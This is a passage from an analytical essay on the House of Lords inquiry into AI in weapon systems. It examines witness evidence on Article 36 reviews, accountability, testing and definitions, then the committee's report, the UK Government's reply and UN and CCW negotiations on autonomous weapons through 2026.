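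Ovink twice raised the harder question of what should happen if an Article 36 review cannot establish that a weapon complies, and left it for the committee to consider. Article 36 does not cover reviews that end in doubt. On a strict reading, a state that cannot determine whether its weapon is lawful has not met its obligation and should not field the weapon. On a looser reading, the weapon passes unless the reviewers find a rule against it. Boulanin's account was closer to the looser reading. He said a weapon that is not prohibited will pass, most likely with recommendations on how to use it lawfully.

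The strict reading makes more sense for AWS because they are so hard to test. Otherwise a developer with poor evidence could have a better chance of approval than one whose thorough tests had exposed a fault. The strict reading need not lead to a complete ban, since reviewers could approve a weapon only for the conditions in which the evidence was convincing, such as attacks on radars in an empty desert.

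Outsiders cannot tell which reading governments follow. Boulanin had heard that the United States had reviewed some autonomous weapons, but he could offer no evidence. Ovink wanted states to share good practice in their reviews, especially to help other states. Afina added that approval may not stay valid as a system changes, and called for constant monitoring and audits. The treaty obligation does not bind the United States or Israel, which never joined Additional Protocol I, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

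### Lord Houghton's question

At question 20 Lord Houghton asked the witnesses to be "not cautionary but very positive". He asked how the UK could obey the law and still get the benefits of AI, and suggested three ways that needed no new law. The UK could ban particular systems that were illegal or that even their developers did not understand, put technical limits on a weapon's autonomy, or strengthen the orders that already govern the battlefield, such as rules of engagement. He also asked what "appropriate human involvement" and "meaningful human control" would then mean in practice.

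Boulanin replied that designers can restrict the types of target a weapon attacks, and that a commander can let it search for ten minutes instead of three hours, or put up fences and warn civilians to keep away. He said an operator can also supervise the weapon and step in, but supervision alone may not be enough because people tend to trust machines too much. He explained that some governments dislike the word "control" because others might take it to mean actively controlling the weapon at all times.

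Ovink then said that nobody had shown that an algorithm could reliably make the judgments the law requires, and quoted Guterres's call for prohibition. This gave Lord Houghton the impression that a human could never delegate to a fully autonomous weapon. He asked why delegating would be unlawful if the weapon was fully tested and explainable, and constant evaluation had shown its risk of breaking IHL to be acceptable.

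Ovink left the question of prohibition to member states. He doubted that any test could show that an AI weapon would "definitely behave" in a specific way in battle, and called that assumption "a very big 'if'". He added that a human would have to be accountable for the weapon even if it were completely explainable.

Lord Houghton said that a human would be responsible, because a minister would have approved the delegation. Ovink agreed that the minister would be legally responsible, and Lord Houghton answered that ministers bear this responsibility whenever they authorise lethal force. Ovink then questioned how far anyone could hold the minister accountable for deviations that the minister could not reasonably be expected to understand. Lord Houghton remarked that humans are sometimes as likely as machines to make mistakes, and turned to Afina.

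Lord Houghton had the stronger argument on the narrow legal point. Ovink named no rule that the hypothetical weapon would break, and he conceded that the minister would be responsible. Lord Houghton had assumed an acceptable risk, but Ovink asked for near certainty, which no army demands of its soldiers or missiles.

But Ovink was right that the question assumed most of what was in dispute. If engineers cannot yet produce convincing evidence about a weapon that uses machine learning, a minister cannot make an informed decision to accept the risk. Lord Houghton's argument explains what a government might do with such evidence but does not show that any government has it.

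Ovink's point about fairness is also stronger than his brief answer made it sound. War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, such as intent. A minister who approves a weapon because it tested well, and is appalled when it kills a family, probably has none. Better testing therefore weakens the case for punishing anybody. A well-made missile that veers off course raises the same problem, and nobody proposes to ban missiles for that reason, but an AWS also selects the target, a decision for which a soldier might otherwise have had to answer.

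Boulanin gave a better legal reply at question 21. He told the Bishop of Coventry that distinction and proportionality call for judgments that humans must ultimately make, so states cannot fully automate them. He presented this as one fairly widely shared interpretation. If it is correct, a minister's general approval is not enough, because a minister in London cannot weigh the harm to civilians from an attack that will happen next month in a place nobody has yet chosen. A commander closer to the attack would have to make that judgment and set limits tight enough for it to remain valid when the weapon fires. The stricter battlefield orders that Lord Houghton himself suggested could require this.

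Afina did not think accountability was the main problem, since "there will always be a human accountable". Somebody can always take political responsibility, and a state answers for its armed forces even when no individual has committed a crime. Criminal guilt is less certain, for the reason Ovink hinted at. Afina preferred to ask where autonomy would do more good than harm. She said human approval might be necessary in a crowded city, but in very fast situations human slowness could make it harder to obey the law. A company had told her about targeting software that freezes until an operator confirms that the target is lawful, though this pause helps only if the operator has the time and information to say no.

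### What states did next

In July 2023 Guterres published *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief urging states to conclude a binding treaty on AWS by 2026. He proposed prohibiting those that work without human control or oversight and cannot be used lawfully, and regulating the rest. Ovink had told Lord Grocott almost the same thing four months earlier, so his unusually firm "should be prohibited" probably reflected a position already taking shape inside the UN rather than just a personal opinion. In October 2023 Guterres and the president of the ICRC jointly called for a treaty by 2026. The two organisations were still pressing for rules in August 2026 (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

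The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, backed further work on AWS by large majorities. In December 2023, 152 states voted for its first resolution on the subject and four voted against. A year later, 166 voted for another, which led to consultations in New York. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions are not binding, and a government could vote for more discussion without wanting a treaty.

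In Geneva in November 2023, the CCW states gave the GGE a new mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which Ovink had also described as an open question. The group's drafts of 2024 and 2025 characterised a lethal AWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without intervention by a human operator. This wording is neutral about technology, as Ovink had predicted, and close to Boulanin's definition. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal AWS. Ovink's statement that no agreed definition existed is therefore now out of date, although the text is not a treaty.

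The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November 2026. In a video message, Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026). Because the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, the opponents could insist on weaker wording.

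Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, gives the most detailed account of the bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By the last night, the "protocol" had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still included an instruction to "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and within 90 minutes both were gone. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status remains undecided.

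The conference president, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement. He said the next two years should establish which weapons IHL can forbid and which ones states can regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). That resembles the two-tier approach as Ovink described it to Lord Browne, without Guterres's wider moral objection. The two-year timetable also means that the talks missed Guterres's deadline, as Mills notes in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (2026).

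Some observers and former military officials now want states to consider talks outside the CCW, where most governments could go ahead without Russia or the United States. States negotiated the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions this way, but a treaty on autonomous weapons reached like this would fall short of the universal regulation Ovink wanted.

The UN has started a broader effort on military AI. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that UNIDIR planned to launch an international forum on 22 October for people from every relevant sector. The forum is part of a centre on AI, peace and security that UNIDIR set up that summer with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. UNIDIR's head, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do. The centre also plans to work on the voluntary guidelines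 for companies and on the misuse of AI by armed groups, two concerns that Ovink had raised with the Lords. Russia and the United States may have been willing to fund the centre because, unlike a treaty, it does not commit them to any limits on their weapons.

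## What the committee's report took from the evidence

The committee published its report eight months after Ovink gave evidence. It agreed with him about most of the risks and went further than he had on definitions and nuclear weapons, but it left out the civilian half of his one recommendation. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords*, published by the Ministry of Defence in February 2024, reprints the committee's 36 conclusions and recommendations and replies to them. The committee credited none of the 36 to a particular witness, so a match with Ovink's evidence shows that it agreed with him, but not that he changed anyone's mind.

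Witnesses from different fields shared some of his views. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford philosopher of technology, said that AI's predictability problems were "intrinsic to the technology itself", according to a transcript published by UK Parliament. At the same session, Verity Coyle of Amnesty International called for a legally binding instrument. Computer Weekly reported in *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told* that lawyers and software engineers had told the committee that AI could not judge whether an attack was proportionate.

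| Subject, with the report's paragraph numbers | Ovink | The committee | Others who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing (90–91) | No clearly proven method exists for adaptable systems | Testing for every scenario may be impossible, so the Government must develop standards | Calder, van Diggelen, Taddeo |
| Training data (79–80) | Military datasets are small and narrow | Real-world data is scarce and often poor | Afina, Calder |
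| Armed groups (134–135) | They can probably field such weapons already | They could build them from civilian drones and software | Boulanin |
| Escalation (149) | Leaders may have less time and not know who attacked | The UK must not use AWS in ways that raise the risk | Afina, Boulanin |
| Article 36 reviews (183) | What if a review cannot establish compliance? | The Government must show Parliament that its reviews work | Afina, Boulanin |
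| Accountability (188) | Responsibility cannot pass to machines | Accountability cannot pass to machines | Afina, Boulanin |
| International rules (204) | Prohibit weapons that nobody can use lawfully | Prohibit them, through an instrument agreed swiftly | Coyle |
| Standards (213) | Responsible practice throughout the life of AI, including civilian AI | British leadership on standards throughout the life of AWS | Afina |

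### Testing and data

Ovink had asked how any test could satisfy the committee that a weapon would "definitely behave" as intended in battle. The committee accepted his account of the problem but did not treat it as a reason to give up on the weapons. Instead of certainty, it wanted systems to meet "sufficient, context appropriate standards of reliability and predictability" before they entered service, which is close to Lord Houghton's idea of an acceptable risk. It also told the Government to develop those standards, covering data, transparency, resilience and how people work with the machine.

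The ministry agreed that testing must be rigorous and called its existing processes "robust and effective". It promised to review its standards and update them where necessary. It also accepted, as Ovink had said, that a model may need retraining and retesting when a force changes where or how it uses it. It did not say how much testing would be enough for a weapon that nobody can test completely.

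On data, the committee raised a problem that Calder had touched on but Ovink had not: when the armed forces buy a model from a company, they may be unable to inspect its training data. The committee proposed audits, independent certification and data-sharing with allies. Sharing would make the datasets bigger, but it might do less about the narrowness that worried Ovink, since Britain's closest allies fought in many of the same recent wars. The ministry said it was already pursuing such partnerships, and would look at making suppliers disclose more about their models and how they trained them.

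Ovink had also written in his footnote to the transcript that the public could see little of how armed forces pursue responsible AI. The committee made the same complaint about the ministry. The Government had said transparency and challenge were central to its approach, but the committee had "not found this yet to be the case". The ministry admitted it had more to do and promised to publish the minutes of its AI ethics panel, which had met six times since 2021.

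### Reviews, accountability and human control

The committee's recommendation on Article 36 reviews concentrated on weapons that continue learning after deployment, and asked the Government to set thresholds for a new review. This was closer to what Boulanin and Afina had said, and did not address Ovink's question about a review that ends in doubt. The ministry replied that reviews were not "simple 'review and release' events", and that "material changes" to a weapon would require another one. It gave no threshold, leaving open whether, for example, an update that lets a drone recognise one more type of truck would be material. It did say that it was sharing lessons with other countries, as Ovink had urged states to do.

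Ovink is one of the less likely sources for the committee's sentence "Accountability cannot be transferred to machines", although it resembles his evidence. He had said "responsibility", while the GGE's guiding principles contain the committee's exact wording. The UK Government had used similar language too. According to another transcript published by UK Parliament, a witness on 29 June 2023 found it "heartening" that ministers had said so clearly that neither responsibility nor accountability could pass to a machine.

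The ministry "entirely" agreed with it, and said that the chain of command and the rules of engagement already assign accountability. Those establish who is formally accountable for a weapon. Ovink raised the harder question of whether it is fair to blame a minister or an officer for a weapon's behaviour that they could not reasonably have foreseen. Neither the committee's recommendations nor the ministry's reply settled this.

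The ministry provided some of the practical detail about human involvement that Lord Houghton had wanted from the witnesses. It said that a battle at sea, or a fast air-defence system, might justify more autonomy than a complex city would. Ovink had made a similar point about Phalanx, and Afina about crowded areas. The ministry also explained that people exercise judgement at many stages, from policy and testing to the investigation after an attack, and that some of these people do not deploy the weapon themselves. This explanation does not answer UNA-UK's earlier complaint about the phrase "context-appropriate", because a weapon could have plenty of human involvement before its launch and none in the hour when it picks its target.

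### Escalation and nuclear weapons

The closest match in wording concerns escalation. *Aspiration vs reality*, UK Parliament's online summary of the report, says the danger of compressed decision time is that it leads to "increased tensions, miscommunication, and misunderstanding". Ovink had listed the same three things in the same order at question 15. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, although the words may be UNODA's stock language rather than his own, and the committee also heard from his colleague Christopher King. The argument was not unique to UNODA, since Afina and Boulanin both endorsed it.

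Ovink had raised the nuclear danger but proposed nothing specific. The committee went much further, asking the Government to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings, make decisions and send orders to their nuclear forces. According to a UK Parliament transcript, the committee heard at the June session where King appeared that human control of the launch was not sufficient. Decision-makers would also need accurate information and the "longest decision-making window possible".

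It is not obvious how far such a ban should reach. According to *Building a smarter smartbomb* (2024), a law-firm summary from Technology's Legal Edge, the committee accepted that AI could improve the detection of an attack. Lord Lisvane acknowledged in an interview published by Airforce Technology that AI-enabled intelligence might feed into political decisions. Early warning is usually considered part of nuclear command and control, so a complete ban would rule out software that might spot a false alarm. But exempting early warning would leave AI in a system where a mistake could start a war.

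The Government did not take up the ban. It repeated its commitment to keep human political control of British nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and said it was encouraging other nuclear states to promise the same. This commitment rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but it does not address Ovink's concern, because a prime minister with four minutes to judge a computer's warning is still in control. In February 2025 the defence minister Lord Coaker told a peer that only the Prime Minister could authorise the use of the weapons, and declined to discuss command and control in detail (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Weapons*, 2025).

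### Two definitions and a refusal

Ovink had avoided defining autonomous weapons, but the committee proposed two definitions and wanted the Government to adopt them "without further delay". It defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets "with lethal force" without further input from an operator. A partially autonomous weapon has some decision-making autonomy in critical functions, such as identifying or intercepting a target. The first definition resembles Boulanin's, but its wording is even closer to that of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons.

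Both definitions meet Ovink's test of describing what a weapon does rather than the technology inside it, but they have weaknesses. The words "with lethal force" exclude Coyle's example to the committee of a swarm that immobilises people without killing them. The second definition is so broad that it might cover many guided missiles already in service.

The Government said that it respected the committee's argument but did not intend to adopt any official definition "at this time". It argued mainly that campaigners tended to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems. It called this a threat to British defence interests, "at the worst possible time", given Russia's war in Ukraine. It expected adversaries to use international pressure and legal instruments to hold back responsible countries while developing unsafe weapons themselves.

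Ovink had also warned against rigid national definitions, but he was worried that a definition might keep a country out of a future treaty, whereas the Government was worried that it might help to bring such a treaty about.

The ministry also had a technical objection, which has some merit. The committee's definition depends on what a weapon *can* do, whatever limits its users place on it. Phalanx can fire on its own, so it would count as fully autonomous even when its crew has set it to wait for approval. But the committee wanted to prohibit only weapons that fail to comply with IHL, and classifying Phalanx as fully autonomous does no harm unless someone bans all fully autonomous weapons. A definition could also refer to the mode in which a crew is using the weapon.

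The refusal is harder to reconcile with the rest of the Government's policy. In the same reply, the Government opposed the creation and use of any AWS that would operate without meaningful human control. Its existing policy singled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which comes close to a definition. The Government seems to have been protecting its freedom to argue about borderline weapons later, which is useful in a negotiation but makes it harder for Parliament to check what ministers have promised.

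The Lords returned to the question of a definition when they debated the report on 19 April 2024. Lord Clement-Jones criticised the lack of one and quoted Guterres, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024). Lord Holmes, in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*, argued for a meaningful definition and said it was "time to legislate". Earl Attlee, whose speech is also in Parallel Parliament, was "relaxed" about having none, because a definition might exclude developments that nobody had anticipated. His argument is much closer to Ovink's remark about chess than to anything in the ministry's reply. It is a weaker objection to a definition based on function, because a weapon that selects its own targets would still meet that definition if the technology changed.

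### An international instrument

The committee called for "swift agreement of an effective international instrument" and wanted the UK to help lead the effort, whereas Ovink had left such decisions to member states. They were close on substance, since both would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with IHL. According to UK Parliament, "instrument" could mean a binding treaty or non-binding measures that clarify existing law. Ovink had also called the choice between these an open question. Coyle had asked for a binding treaty, so the committee's recommendation did not go as far as hers.

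That wording also made it easier for the Government to reply without conceding much. The Government restated its view that existing law was enough and called the GGE the right place for negotiations. It pointed out that in March 2023, the month of Ovink's session, it had co-sponsored draft articles that included measures against autonomous weapons that by their nature cannot be used lawfully. In May it had joined 51 other states in acknowledging that IHL already prohibits some weapons. The UK had accepted the narrower kind of prohibition that Ovink described but still saw no need for a new treaty.

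Drone Wars UK suggested that the inquiry had influenced the UK's vote in November 2023 for the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons. That is possible, as ministers knew the committee was about to report. But the UK had signed the 70-state statement a year earlier, before the committee existed, and the resolution did not commit the UK to a treaty.

### Benefits and the missing civilian half

Ovink had said that nobody had yet demonstrated gains in accuracy. The committee thought that AI-enabled weapons could offer "step changes" in speed, efficiency and accuracy, and that these capabilities, "if realised", might reduce casualties. The two positions are compatible but differ in emphasis. Lord Houghton's speech to the Lords in April 2024, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, may help to explain the difference. He said the committee had probably thought it faced "a prevailing sense of negativity"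 about AI and autonomous weapons.

The committee also wanted the Government to find out who was right by comparing autonomous weapons with ordinary and human-operated ones, allowing for the mistakes that people make. Lord Houghton had ended his exchange with Ovink on the subject of human error, and such a comparison could supply the evidence that Ovink found lacking. The ministry replied that it would study where AI outperforms people, but its priority was to learn how to get the best from people and machines working together.

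The committee was slightly more cautious than Ovink about what armed groups could already do. It wanted the Government to defend the public against these groups' weapons and to limit the spread of the components. The ministry cited existing export controls and the Home Office's counter-drone unit, which works with police forces to detect and track drones. Export controls may slow the sale of specialised parts, but they are less useful against open-source software, which the committee had identified as part of the problem.

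Ovink's own recommendation fared worst, because the committee took up only its military half. The committee called for British leadership on standards "at every stage of the lifecycle", but only for AWS and military AI. Its wording is closer to Afina's recommendation that the UK be "a careful leader in the responsible development of AI". The committee did not ask civilian developers, in any of its 36 conclusions, to consider how others might turn their work into weapons.

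This was partly because the House had set up the committee to examine weapons. Still, the committee had accepted that armed groups could build weapons from civilian technology. It looked for remedies in defence and in controls on proliferation, whereas Ovink would have started with the engineers. The Government "entirely" agreed with the recommendation on standards, which required little of anyone outside defence.

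### UK policy since the reply

Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) called the committee's report "hardly radical" but found some of its recommendations useful. The ministry ended its reply by saying that "Proceed with caution" mirrored its own approach, so it too seems to have found the report unthreatening. In the April debate, Lord Lisvane welcomed parts of that reply, and Baroness Hodgson, who had attended Ovink's session, returned to the limits of testing and the danger from armed groups (Parallel Parliament).

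The ministry had promised detailed rules on dependable AI for early 2024, but published them that November, after a change of government. The rules set out who is accountable for an AI project and how teams should manage its risks. They were the ministry's main practical response to the committee's call for standards.

The Lords committee ceased to exist once it reported, so it could not keep pressing ministers. When the House of Commons Defence Committee reported on military AI in January 2025, it acknowledged the ethical questions but decided not to duplicate the Lords' work. Its report focused on whether Britain could develop and deploy the technology, and urged closer partnership between the defence industries of Britain, Australia and the United States.

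The Government's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for much greater use of AI and autonomy. It also called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would link sensors, commanders and weapons so that forces could strike faster. Faster targeting is a military advantage, but it is also the sort of change that Ovink had feared would leave rival governments less time to think.

On 5 June 2026 the Conservative peer Baroness Helic told the Lords that autonomous weapons might be as significant a threshold as nuclear arms, but were cheap, scalable and hard to contain. She pressed the Government on what it was doing to build international controls (UK Defence Journal, *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment, peer warns*, 2026).
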